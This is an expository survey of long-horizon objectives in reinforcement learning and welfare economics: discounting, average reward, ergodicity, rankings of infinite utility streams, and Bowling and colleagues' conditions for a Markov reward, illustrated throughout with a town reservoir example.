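A recent application involves language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Training usually rewards a correct final answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, so a short correct answer and a long one tie. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, break the tie by treating each token (a word or part of one) as a time step and discounting the reward. If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, and its correct responses take *L* tokens on average, then for γ near 1 its score is approximately

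*p* × (1 − (1 − γ)(*L* − 1))

As γ approaches 1, any difference in accuracy outweighs any difference in length. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy available and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct responses. They also prove that such a policy exists for any finite set of candidates, even if the set leaves out the best policy overall. But γ has to be high enough. If one model is right 90 percent of the time using 200 tokens and another is right 80 percent of the time using 100, the more accurate model scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9988.

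The experiments compared four models trained with and without discounting. The discount applied only to the reward for correctness and counted only reasoning tokens, and the amount of training text was kept comparable. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, discounting shortened Qwen2.5 7B's responses by 22 percent, from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1 percent. It shortened Llama 3 8B's responses by 13 percent, and accuracy went from 80.9 to 81.1 percent. On the harder MATH test, both models' responses became more than a fifth shorter, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Two larger models, tested on four other sets of problems, gave shorter responses on all of them. Their accuracy rose on three sets and fell on the fourth, which consisted of olympiad problems, where Phi-4's fell from 36.9 to 35.7 percent.

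For each model, Ayoub and colleagues chose the γ that gave the shortest responses without lowering training accuracy. The results therefore show that a suitable γ exists and can be found through trial runs. When they lowered γ further for another model, its responses kept getting shorter but its accuracy eventually fell, as the theory predicts.

### When averaging and discounting agree

Hutter proved a more general connection between the two ways of scoring an endless stream. The discounted score from step *k* is the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onwards, divided by the total weight on those steps, so that a constant reward of 1 scores 1. The limit of this score as *k* grows is called the limiting discounted value. If this limit and the long-run average both exist, they are equal. The theorem holds for any environment and any weights that have a finite sum and never rise over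 time.

The long-run average and the limiting discounted value can each exist without the other. If good years worth 1 alternate with bad years worth 0, the long-run average is 1/2. But an agent with γ = 0.9 values the future at 0.526 before a good year and 0.474 before a bad one, so its discounted value has no limit. Now suppose the runs of good and bad years double in length: 1 good year, 2 bad, 4 good, 8 bad, and so on. Each run is long enough to shift the whole average, which keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Some discount weights that fall very slowly still give this stream a limiting discounted value of 1/2, because the agent's effective horizon grows fast enough to cover more and more runs.

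Which case applies depends on how fast the horizon grows. If it grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, a stream with a long-run average also has a limiting discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to age, a stream with a limiting discounted value also has a long-run average. Under the power discounting of the previous section, the horizon grows exactly in proportion to age, so either both limits exist or neither does.

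The theorem compares two scores for the same stream, so it does not imply that an agent would choose the same stream under both criteria. At γ = 0.8, a discounting agent still picks Drain in the first year, even though Drain's average and limiting discounted value are both 0 and Build's are both 1.5.

### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) raise a stronger objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. They argue that for many agents, discounting does not define a best policy at all. Their argument concerns continuing tasks, which never end or restart, and agents that use function approximation. Such an agent stores its policy in a compact form, such as a neural network, that cannot represent every possible policy.

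By the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can choose its action separately for each state, but it may not exist if the policy is too compact to allow this. For example, a reservoir controller might have to use one release rule whether the reservoir is full or depleted. If a generous rule has a discounted value of 12 starting from full and 3 from depleted, and a cautious rule has 10 and 6, neither rule is at least as good as the other in both states, so neither is optimal.

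Picking a policy requires a single score for each one, which means deciding how much weight to give each state. Naik and colleagues consider the natural weightings. Putting all the weight on the starting state overemphasises the beginning of a long life, and the agent may never see that state again. Weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there makes the discount factor γ irrelevant. If the present state follows those long-run frequencies, the expected reward at every later step is the policy's average reward, so the discounted sum is that average divided by 1 − γ. Changing γ then rescales every policy's score by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. Letting γ approach 1 also leads back to the average. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximise average reward directly.

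They add that this equivalence doesn't make ordinary discounted algorithms safe at every γ, because those algorithms pick whichever action has the highest discounted value in the current state. If such an algorithm is repeatedly offered a reward of 1 now or 2 after five steps, it takes the 1 when γ is low.

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper claims more than their argument establishes. The discounted value from a given starting distribution is a valid objective to maximise, and *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines the discounted objective that way. Naik and colleagues' argument supports the narrower claim that this is often the wrong objective. The argument is persuasive for a system that routes internet traffic for years from an arbitrary first state. It is much weaker for the town, which has to make its choice starting from today's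 water level, especially if γ reflects a real risk that the scheme ends.

Scoring from the start has a drawback, though. A controller that starts with a full reservoir would adopt the generous rule, but it would switch to the cautious one if it reconsidered once the reservoir was depleted. Exponential discounting therefore no longer guarantees time consistency when the agent can choose only among restricted policies.

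Dewanto and Gallagher defend discounting on practical grounds. With discounting, each round of the standard calculation shrinks the error in the estimated values by at least a factor of γ, so the estimates are certain to converge, while the basic undiscounted version may not. Discounting also makes the estimates less noisy, though it adds some statistical bias. It also requires no assumption about whether the agent can get permanently stuck in one part of the environment.

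Average reward, the proposed remedy, gives each policy a single number only if the policy's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. Naik and colleagues treat this as a mild assumption, but it fails in the reservoir example, where a policy can average 1.5 from a full reservoir but every policy averages 0 from an empty one. When choices are irreversible, average reward may therefore need weights on starting states too, which is the same problem that was supposed to rule out discounting.

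### Expected value and growth in one lifetime

Average reward, as usually defined, also averages over possible outcomes, so it can equal a value that none of those outcomes would produce. Suppose a new dam design has an even chance of yielding 3.2 every year forever or nothing ever. Its expected average is 1.6, which beats Build's 1.5. But the town will average either 3.2 or 0, however long it runs the dam.

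The gap can be more surprising when gains compound. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round. After two rounds, a player who began with 100 has 225, 90, 90 or 36, with equal probability. The mean is 110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so typical wealth shrinks by about 5 percent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 13,150 and the median is about 0.52. A few extremely lucky runs account for nearly all of the expected value, and only about 14 percent of players have more than they started with.

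In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) explain the gap with logarithms. Multiplying wealth by a factor adds the logarithm of that factor to the logarithm of wealth, and over many rounds the average change in the logarithm converges to its expected value for practically every player. Here that value is about −0.053 a round. If players can stake any fraction of their wealth, staking everything maximises expected wealth, but staking a quarter maximises the expected change in the logarithm, and therefore long-run growth. With a quarter staked, typical wealth grows by about 0.6 percent a round, reaching about 186 after 100 rounds.

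Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic when the average over many parallel runs equals the average along one long run. The coin game isn't ergodic, and they argue that average-reward methods don't solve it, because these still take an expected value first and so favor staking everything. In their other example, a delivery robot earns about 89 points a trip on a direct route, with a 1 percent chance of destruction each time, or 80 on a safe route. The direct route is better for a single trip, but by the 23rd trip the safe route has the higher expected total, and in the long run the direct route averages 0. Maximizing expected value over enough trips therefore leads to the right route, whereas in the coin game, maximizing it over more rounds only makes staking everything look better.

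In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), a standard learning algorithm learned a policy that lost money in the coin game, but learned a winning one when the rewards were transformed to make them ergodic. *Beyond expected value* (2025) makes the agent's objective a weighted mix of expected return and long-run growth, with growth estimated from the geometric mean of recent rewards. Researchers have so far tried these methods only on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

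Human behaviour partly follows the same logic. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) reports that people were more averse to risk when gambles multiplied their wealth than when gambles added to it, and that their risk aversion was close to the level that maximises growth. Neither objective is right for everyone. An investor who pools the winnings of very many independent players can collect close to the expected value, but a town with only one reservoir cannot.

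Both objectives lie on a scale of risk-sensitive criteria. For a total reward *S*, the entropic criterion is (1/θ) ln E[e^(θS)], where E denotes the expected value. *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2024) studies its long-run average per step. The criterion is risk-averse when θ is negative and risk-seeking when θ is positive, and it becomes the ordinary expected total as θ approaches 0. In the coin game, let *S* be the total change in the logarithm of wealth. Then θ = 1 ranks policies by expected wealth, and θ = 0 ranks them by growth in one lifetime. Maximising expected wealth is therefore risk-seeking with respect to growth.

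The new dam design's score depends on whether chance acts every year or only once. If each year independently yields 3.2 or 0, then θ = −0.1 gives a score of 1.47 a year, just below Build's 1.5. If a single toss settles the yield forever, the long-run score is 0 for every negative θ, so a designer who wanted only a little caution would get an agent that judges permanent gambles entirely by their worst case. The score is 0 because the half chance of getting nothing keeps the expectation above 1/2, so its logarithm stays bounded and tends to 0 when divided by an ever longer lifetime.

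Discounting shrinks later rewards, so a risk-averse agent treats later gambles almost neutrally. The best discounted policy usually changes over time, and the classical proof of Blackwell optimality no longer applies. Bäuerle and colleagues prove a weaker result for environments without traps. If the designer picks any step and applies the discounted agent's rule for that step forever, the resulting policy is optimal for the risk-sensitive long-run average, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. How close it must be can depend on the step picked.

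## Ranking endless futures when every time counts equally

A discounted sum gives people less weight the later they live. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey objected to this in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), a paper on how much of its income a nation should save. He called the practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of the imagination. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, points out that even a discount of 1 percent a year leaves welfare a century away with only about 37 percent of its value.

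Without discounting, the total over an endless future is usually infinite, so Ramsey instead added up how far each year falls short of Bliss, his name for the highest level of enjoyment that he assumed the nation could reach or approach. If Bliss for the reservoir is 1.5 a year, the most that any of the plans can sustain, Build's total shortfall is 30 and Dawdle's is 60, so Build is better. But Steady falls short by 0.5 every year, and Drain by 1.5 every year after the first. Both total shortfalls are infinite, so the method can't compare them. Under this method, people today would also have to save heavily. With Ramsey's illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it.

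### Anonymity and the Pareto principle

Economists later turned Ramsey's objection into a formal condition called anonymity, under which swapping the rewards of any two years leaves a stream equally good. For example, the stream (3, 1, 2, 2, 2, …) is exactly as good as (1, 3, 2, 2, 2, …). Repeated swaps can rearrange the rewards of any finite number of years.

A ranking that treated all streams as equal would satisfy anonymity, so economists add the Pareto principle, under which one stream is better than another if it is higher at some time and never lower. This makes (1, 4, 2, 2, 2, …) better than (1, 3, 2, 2, 2, …). Together, the two principles can also rank streams that neither can rank alone. For example, (1, 4, 2, 2, 2, …) is better than (3, 1, 2, 2, 2, …), because swapping the first two years of the second stream gives the equally good (1, 3, 2, 2, 2, …).

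If all futures have the same finite length, the ordinary sum satisfies both principles. For endless futures, the discounted sum satisfies the Pareto principle but not anonymity. The long-run average satisfies anonymity but not the Pareto principle, because one extra good year doesn't change it.

Anonymity must be limited to finite rearrangements. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) each contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so an infinite rearrangement turns one into the other, and anonymity under that rearrangement would rank them equally. But the second is higher in year 2 and never lower, so the Pareto principle ranks it above the first.

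### Why no score satisfies both

In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond found the first conflict between the two principles. He considered streams whose rewards can be any number from 0 to 1, and proved that a complete ranking satisfying anonymity and the Pareto principle can't be continuous. Suppose every stream in a series is at least as good as *x*, and the largest difference in any year between these streams and *y* shrinks to zero as the series goes on. Continuity requires that *y* is also at least as good as *x*.

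A short construction shows the problem. Raising each of 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 by 1/4 gives 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, which is the original list with the 0 replaced by a 1. The same happens for any *n* when 0, 1/*n*, …, (*n* − 1)/*n* are each raised by 1/*n*. Now let the stream *y* start with 0, followed by the fractions 1/*n*, 2/*n*, …, (*n* − 1)/*n* for *n* = 2, then for *n* = 3, and so on. Let *x* be the same stream with 1 in place of the first 0. By the Pareto principle, *x* is better than *y*.

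But raising the opening 0 and the fractions in block *n* by 1/*n* turns *y* into a rearrangement of *x*, so by anonymity the altered stream is exactly as good as *x*. As *n* grows, the change in any single year shrinks to zero. A continuous ranking must therefore rank *y* at least as high as *x*, which contradicts the Pareto principle. In practice, if all years count equally, errors too small to notice in any one year can add up to a fixed loss.

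In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that, even without continuity, no function from streams to real numbers satisfies both anonymity and the Pareto principle. This holds even if each year's reward can only be 0 or 1. Such a function would require uncountably many non-overlapping intervals of real numbers, and the real line has room for only countably many.

Suppose we list the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5 and so on. For any number *r* between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that gives 1 in year *n* if the *n*th fraction is below *r*, and 0 otherwise. Let z(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to 1. The Pareto principle requires z(r) to score higher than x(r), so there is a gap between their scores.

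For any number *s* larger than *r*, the stream x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) does, and also in infinitely many other years, because infinitely many fractions lie between *r* and *s*. If the year changed in z(r) is one of these other years, x(s) is better than z(r) by the Pareto principle. Otherwise, we can swap the changed year's value in z(r) with the value in one of these years. For *r* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.45, for example, we can swap the values in years 1 and 7. The swapped stream is as good as z(r) by anonymity, and x(s) is better than the swapped stream by the Pareto principle, so x(s) is again better than z(r). In both cases, the whole gap for *r* lies below the gap for *s*.

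Every number between 0 and 1 therefore needs its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as numbers between 0 and 1. But fractions can be listed one after another and the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot, so the scores cannot exist. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) adapts this technique to show that the scores cannot exist even under a much weaker Pareto principle, which applies only if there are later and later dates by which nearly all the years so far have improved.

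### A ranking that nobody can write down

A ranking does not have to come from scores, and in 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete ranking satisfying anonymity and the Pareto principle exists. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) gives a short version of the argument. Streams that are finite rearrangements of one another form a group. One group ranks above another if some stream in the first is at least as high in every year as some stream in the second. This leaves many pairs of groups unordered, but Edward Szpilrajn proved that any such partial order can be completed. His theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices to be made at once without a rule for making them.

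William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that this reliance is unavoidable. Zame proved that any complete ranking satisfying anonymity and the Pareto principle would imply the existence of a non-measurable set, which cannot be given a consistent size. Lauwers proved that it would imply a non-Ramsey collection, a way of sorting all infinite sets of whole numbers into two classes so that every infinite set has infinite subsets in both. Nobody can define either object explicitly, so nobody can state a rule for such a ranking that takes any two streams and determines which one ranks higher. Both results use the Pareto principle as applied so far, where a gain in a single year is enough. Lauwers also covered a weaker version that applies only if infinitely many years are better. In 2011 Ram Sewak Dubey extended his result to a version that applies only if every year is better, for rewards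 that can be any number from 0 to 1.

Zame had also claimed that an anonymous ranking must leave a very large set of pairs without a strict winner. Greinecker and Nielsen disprove this by describing a ranking in which two streams with randomly drawn rewards are almost certain to have a strict winner. In general, though, nobody can find out which of the two streams wins.

### Overtaking

A designer who wants a rule that people can apply might accept one that leaves some pairs of streams unranked. The best-known such rule is overtaking, which the economists Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965. It ranks one stream above another if, from some year onwards, the first stream's running total is always higher.

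Overtaking ranks Build above Dawdle, although their long-run averages are equal. Build's lead starts to grow after year 20, reaches 30 in year 40 and stays there. Overtaking satisfies anonymity because rearranging finitely many years leaves the running total unchanged after the last of those years. It also satisfies the Pareto principle, because a gain in one year raises every later running total.

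Now suppose the town can choose between two release schedules. The first makes years 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on good, and the second makes years 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 and so on good. A good year is worth 1, and any other year is worth 0.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First schedule's running total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Second schedule's running total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
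| First schedule's lead | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The lead keeps changing hands, so neither schedule overtakes the other. Calling them equal would lead to a contradiction. If we add half a point to the first year of the first schedule, the lead becomes 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and keeps crossing zero forever, so the improved schedule is still unranked against the second. If "unranked" meant "equal", the improved and original schedules would both equal the second, and therefore each other. But by the Pareto principle, the improved schedule is better than the original.

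No numerical function preserves all of overtaking's strict rankings either, as Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*.

### Weaker Pareto principles

Another option is to keep anonymity and the score but weaken the Pareto principle. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2021) lists the versions of the principle economists have studied, from strongest to weakest. The table shows the main ones and a newer version called "almost weak".

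| Version | A stream must rank higher if no year is worse and… | Can a score satisfy it together with anonymity? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (used so far) | at least one year is better | Never |
| Infinite | infinitely many years are better | Never |
| Density-one | the share of better years approaches 1 | Only with finitely many reward levels |
| Almost weak | all but finitely many years are better | Only if the reward levels contain no copy of the integers |
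| Weak | every year is better | Only if the reward levels contain no copy of the integers |
| Uniform | every year is better by at least some fixed amount | Yes, for bounded rewards |

"Never" assumes at least two reward levels. A copy of the integers is a set of levels ordered like the integers, with no highest or lowest member. The whole numbers from 1 upwards contain no such set, because every group of them has a lowest member. The numbers between 0 and 1 do contain one, such as …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ….

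With whole-number rewards, the weak version is easy to satisfy by scoring each stream by its worst year, because improving every year also improves the worst one. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, October 2026) proves that the almost weak version is possible under exactly the same condition on reward levels. For whole-number rewards, its method counts the years at the lowest level and ranks the stream with fewer of them higher. If the counts are equal and finite, it compares the counts at the next level up, and so on. It then converts this order into a score. Even rearranging infinitely many years leaves the score unchanged, which is possible only because the Pareto principle is weaker.

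The drawback is that this method gives extreme priority to the worst years. It ranks the stream (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 100, 100, 100, …), so a single slightly worse year outweighs an endless gain of 98 points a year. And once some level occurs infinitely often, higher levels don't affect the ranking. If every odd year is worth 1, raising every even year from 2 to 100 leaves the score unchanged. Taking the four reward levels in order, the method ranks the reservoir plans by how many years are worth 0. Steady has none, Build has 20, Dawdle has 40 and Drain has infinitely many, so the town would choose Steady and never build the dam.

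Later the same month, *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2026) disproved a conjecture from 2021 with a score that works for all rewards from 0 to 1. The score only has to rank a constant stream lower when its first year is lowered, and do the same in some similar cases. It also satisfies stationarity, one of the two conditions from which Koopmans derived exponential discounting. To compare two streams, the method takes thresholds in a fixed order, starting 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, and counts how many years in each stream fall below each threshold. At the first threshold where the counts differ, the stream with the smaller count ranks higher.

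This score jumps at every fraction. A stream worth 0.4999 every year has infinitely many years below 1/2, so it ranks below a stream that gives 0 for a million years and 0.5 ever after, which has only a million such years. If 1/3 came first on the list instead of 1/2, the ranking would reverse. Dubey and colleagues constructed the score to show what is mathematically possible, and it would make a poor objective for a reservoir.

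Nakamura prefers to keep the ranking complete and continuous, and argues that both properties matter ethically as well as technically. Nakamura therefore accepts the uniform version, which leads to the long-run average for every stream that has one. This version permits a ranking in which gains to any finite number of generations, including everyone now alive, count for nothing, even though it is formally only a mild weakening.

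### Chichilnisky's mixture

In the 1990s the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed keeping the strong Pareto principle but replacing anonymity with two other conditions. The first rules out a "dictatorship of the present", in which events far enough in the future can never change which of two futures ranks strictly higher. The second rules out a "dictatorship of the future", in which no finite stretch of years ever matters. The discounted sum violates the first condition when rewards are bounded, and the long-run average violates the second.

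Her criterion adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on the distant future. If the stream converges, that term can be its limit. Suppose each part has a weight of one half, and the discounted part uses γ = 0.95 and is scaled so that a constant reward of 1 scores 1.

| Plan | Discounted part | Limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Steady | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Build | 0.54 | 1.5 | 1.02 |
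| Dawdle | 0.19 | 1.5 | 0.85 |

Discounting alone at this rate favours Steady, but adding the limit puts Build just ahead. The designer has to choose both the discount factor and the mixing weight, and a slightly different weight would reverse the result.

A more serious problem appears if the town can run the reservoir steadily for some years and choose when to start the dam. Starting now scores 1.02. Starting after 50 years scores 1.23, because the discounted part improves and the limit stays at 1.5. Every further delay raises the score towards 1.25, but never starting lowers it to 1. As in Hutter's single-payment example, no starting date is best, and the town might wait forever.

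### Ord's infinite totals

In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord scores streams with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities as well as the ordinary numbers. Others, including Marcus Pivato, had explored this approach earlier.

This method treats each plan's whole sequence of running totals as a single number, called a hyperreal. Steady's running totals are 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls this number ω. From year 20 onwards, Build's running total after *m* years is 1.5(*m* − 20). Changing a finite number of early entries doesn't change which hyperreal a sequence represents, so Build is worth 1.5ω − 30. Dawdle is worth 1.5ω − 60 and Drain is worth 10. The coefficient of ω is the plan's long-run average and the finite part is its bias, so a single value includes both of the previous section's measures. Build beats Dawdle by 30, and it beats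 Steady by 0.5ω − 30, which is infinite.

The two release schedules are harder to compare. The first schedule's lead cycles through 1, 0, −1 and 0, but it must equal a single hyperreal number. An ultrafilter determines which one. It is a consistent way of deciding, for every set of years, whether that set or the years outside it count as "large", and two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a large set. If years 1, 5, 9 and so on form a large set, the first schedule is better by 1. If years 3, 7, 11 and so on form a large set, the second is better by 1. If the even years do, the schedules are equal. Ord gives a more extreme case, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose total is either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2, depending on the ultrafilter.

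One response is to accept only the rankings that hold under every ultrafilter. Ord shows that this gives exactly the overtaking ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked. Fixing one ultrafilter ranks every pair, but the choice is arbitrary, and nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter because its existence depends on the axiom of choice. Ord acknowledges that, by results of Zame and Lauwers, no ranking that satisfies anonymity and the strong Pareto principle can both cover every pair and be fully specified.

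For someone who only wants an order, Ord recommends overtaking as the simpler tool. Hyperreal values also measure how much better one stream is, which helps with gambles. If the dam has an even chance of working as planned or never yielding anything, its expected value is 0.75ω − 15. That is less than Steady's ω, so the town should keep the river running.

Ord also discusses two drawbacks. The first is that delaying the stream (1, 2, 3, …) by a year gives (0, 1, 2, 3, …), which is worth ω less. The delayed stream is lower by 1 in every year, so any version of the Pareto principle in the table requires it to rank lower, although this looks like the impatience that Ramsey condemned. The second is fanaticism, which means that any chance of an infinite total outweighs every finite benefit, as long as its probability is an ordinary positive number. A one-in-a-trillion chance of Steady forever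 would be worth more than any certain benefit that ends. Ord's best guess is that the remedy lies in limits on how much morality can demand, so that people may sometimes choose the worse option.

### If the future might end

This problem may not matter, because no reservoir lasts forever. If everyone knew that the scheme would end in year 1,000, the town could add up 1,000 rewards and satisfy both principles. The town could also handle an unknown end date if the chance of ending were known and the same every year, because the expected total would then be a discounted sum, as the section on discounting explained. Ramsey's objection doesn't apply to this kind of discounting, because people in year 100 count fully if year 100 arrives. He left such risks out of his model and described future wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor it neglected.

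A known yearly risk of ending settles every comparison between bounded streams, though sometimes by a very small margin. With a 1 percent risk, the first release schedule is ahead of the second by about 0.005 points, only because its first good year comes sooner. The choice between Steady and Build, which overtaking decided in Build's favour, now depends on whether the yearly risk is above or below about 2 percent. The disagreement is then about forecasting rather than ethics, so evidence can help.

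Ord points out that the infinities come back if the risk is falling or uncertain. If the scheme has a 1-in-2 chance of ending in its first year, 1 in 3 in its second, 1 in 4 in its third, and so on, it is certain to end eventually, but its expected lifetime is infinite. Uncertainty about a constant risk can have the same effect. If there is a 1/2 chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 10, a 1/4 chance that it is 1 in 20, a 1/8 chance that it is 1 in 40, and so on, the corresponding expected lifetimes are 10, 20, 40 years, and so on. Each possibility adds 5 years to the overall expected lifetime, and there are infinitely many possibilities. The hyperbolic weights that Tannira and Bettencourt derived from an uncertain hazard also have an infinite sum.

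In these cases every possible future is finite, or almost certainly so, but Steady and Build both have infinite expected totals. Ord concludes that economists can't avoid the problem just by denying that the future is endless. He also thinks it premature to adopt pure time preference to avoid it, since that changes how people rank finite futures too.

Overtaking still works if the town compares expected running totals, but the ranking may then depend on very unlikely outcomes. If the risk that the scheme ends is 1 in 2 in the first year, 1 in 3 in the second, 1 in 4 in the third and so on, Build's expected total overtakes Steady's after about 4,300 years instead of 60. The chance that the scheme lasts that long is about 1 in 4,300.

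## Which long-term goals a reward signal can express

Discounted sums, long-run averages and overtaking all combine yearly rewards that somebody has already chosen. Some goals may not break down into such rewards. But in 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step.

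A designer who has not found a suitable reward should keep looking if Sutton's reward hypothesis is true, but if it is false, the goal may have no such reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for a suitable reward to exist, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis.

### Goals as rankings of histories

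Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of finite histories. Because actions have uncertain results, the ranking also covers lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several histories. The ranking does not depend on the environment, which only determines which lotteries an agent can bring about.

Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to justify maximising expected utility.

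- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. A town that prefers a full reservoir to a half-full one must also prefer a coin toss between full and empty to a coin toss between half-full and empty.
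- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if it follows the expected value of some utility function *u*, which assigns each history a number. Only the zero point and the unit of *u* are arbitrary. If the best history has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, a history ranked equal to a 70 percent chance of the best and a 30 percent chance of the worst has utility 0.7.

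With these axioms, the designer can already give the agent a reward at each step equal to the latest increase in the utility of its history. But that increase may depend on everything since the start, so calculating it may require a complete record. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which requires a fifth axiom because it depends only on the latest observation and action.

### The Markov reward theorem

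Let *t* be a transition, meaning one observation and the action that follows it, and let t·h be the history that starts with *t* and continues with *h*. The fifth axiom is temporal γ-indifference. It requires every transition to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two lotteries A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Putting *t* first therefore scales the gap in utility between any two futures by the same factor. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. In the simplest case, γ(t) = 1 and a fair coin decides between a good future and a bad one. If one of the two must begin with a year of repairs, the axiom requires the town to be indifferent about which.

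They prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward *r* and a discount factor γ(t) for each transition such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The main step is to set A to *h* and B to the empty history in the axiom. If the empty history has a utility of 0 and r(t) is the utility of the history that contains only *t*, this gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the theorem's equation. Bowling and colleagues also give a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

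The ranking determines the discount factors as well as the rewards. If one good year has a utility of 1 and two in a row have a utility of 1.9, then the discount factor γ for a good year is 0.9. A constant γ below 1 gives the ordinary discounted sum of rewards, and a constant γ of 1 gives their plain total. A transition with γ = 0 ends an episode, because nothing after it counts.

Bowling and colleagues extend a ranking of finite histories to policies that run forever by preferring one policy to another if, from some step onwards, its lottery over histories is at least as good as the other's. With γ = 1 this closely resembles overtaking, and it leaves the same pairs of policies unranked. For example, it can't rank two release schedules that keep alternating in the lead, even though the town can rank every pair of finite histories.

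### Goals that depend on the past

Suppose the town can draw its water from a northern or a southern channel, and wants to alternate so that each channel can recover. For a single year, it has no preference between them, so the histories "north" and "south" tie. By the fifth axiom, they must still tie after any first year, but the town prefers "north, south" to "north, north". No reward based only on the current year's channel can produce that preference, whatever the discount factors are.

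The goal of avoiding two dry years in a row fails in a different way. Suppose a normal year has no penalty, an isolated dry year has a penalty of 1, and two dry years in a row have a total penalty of 5. The difference in penalty between a normal year and a dry one is 1 at first, but 4 after a dry year, so γ for a dry year would have to be 4. The axiom doesn't allow γ to be above 1, and allowing it wouldn't help, because γ multiplies all later penalties. The history "dry, normal, dry" would have a penalty of 1 + 4 × 1 = 5, although two separate dry years should have a total penalty of only 2.

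Both goals become expressible if the state records the previous year. Bowling and colleagues give a second version of the theorem for this, in which the ranking is that of a designer who may observe more than the agent does. The designer calculates the rewards and sends them to the agent, so the rewards can depend on information that the agent lacks.

### Why the verdicts differ

David Abel, Will Dabney and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in 2021. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel's group started with a fixed environment and defined a goal as a judgement about policies, such as a list of the acceptable ones. They found two kinds of goal that no Markov reward on the environment's own states can express. In one kind, the right action in one state depends on the action taken in another, much as with the two channels.

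The other kind concerns situations that never arise. Suppose two controllers both keep the dam sound forever, but only one would open the emergency gate if the dam cracked, and the town wants that one. Since both controllers produce the same histories, every reward function gives them the same score. Bowling and colleagues would not count this as a counterexample, because they define a goal as a ranking of outcomes, and these outcomes are identical. But a town could reasonably care what its controller would do in an emergency. To express that preference through rewards, the designer has to make the emergency possible, for example by simulating cracks during training.

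Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, take a goal to be a ranking of lotteries over the paths an agent can follow through a Markov environment. To the four standard axioms they add memorylessness, which says that two futures starting from the same state keep their order whatever path led there. This gives almost the same equation,

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

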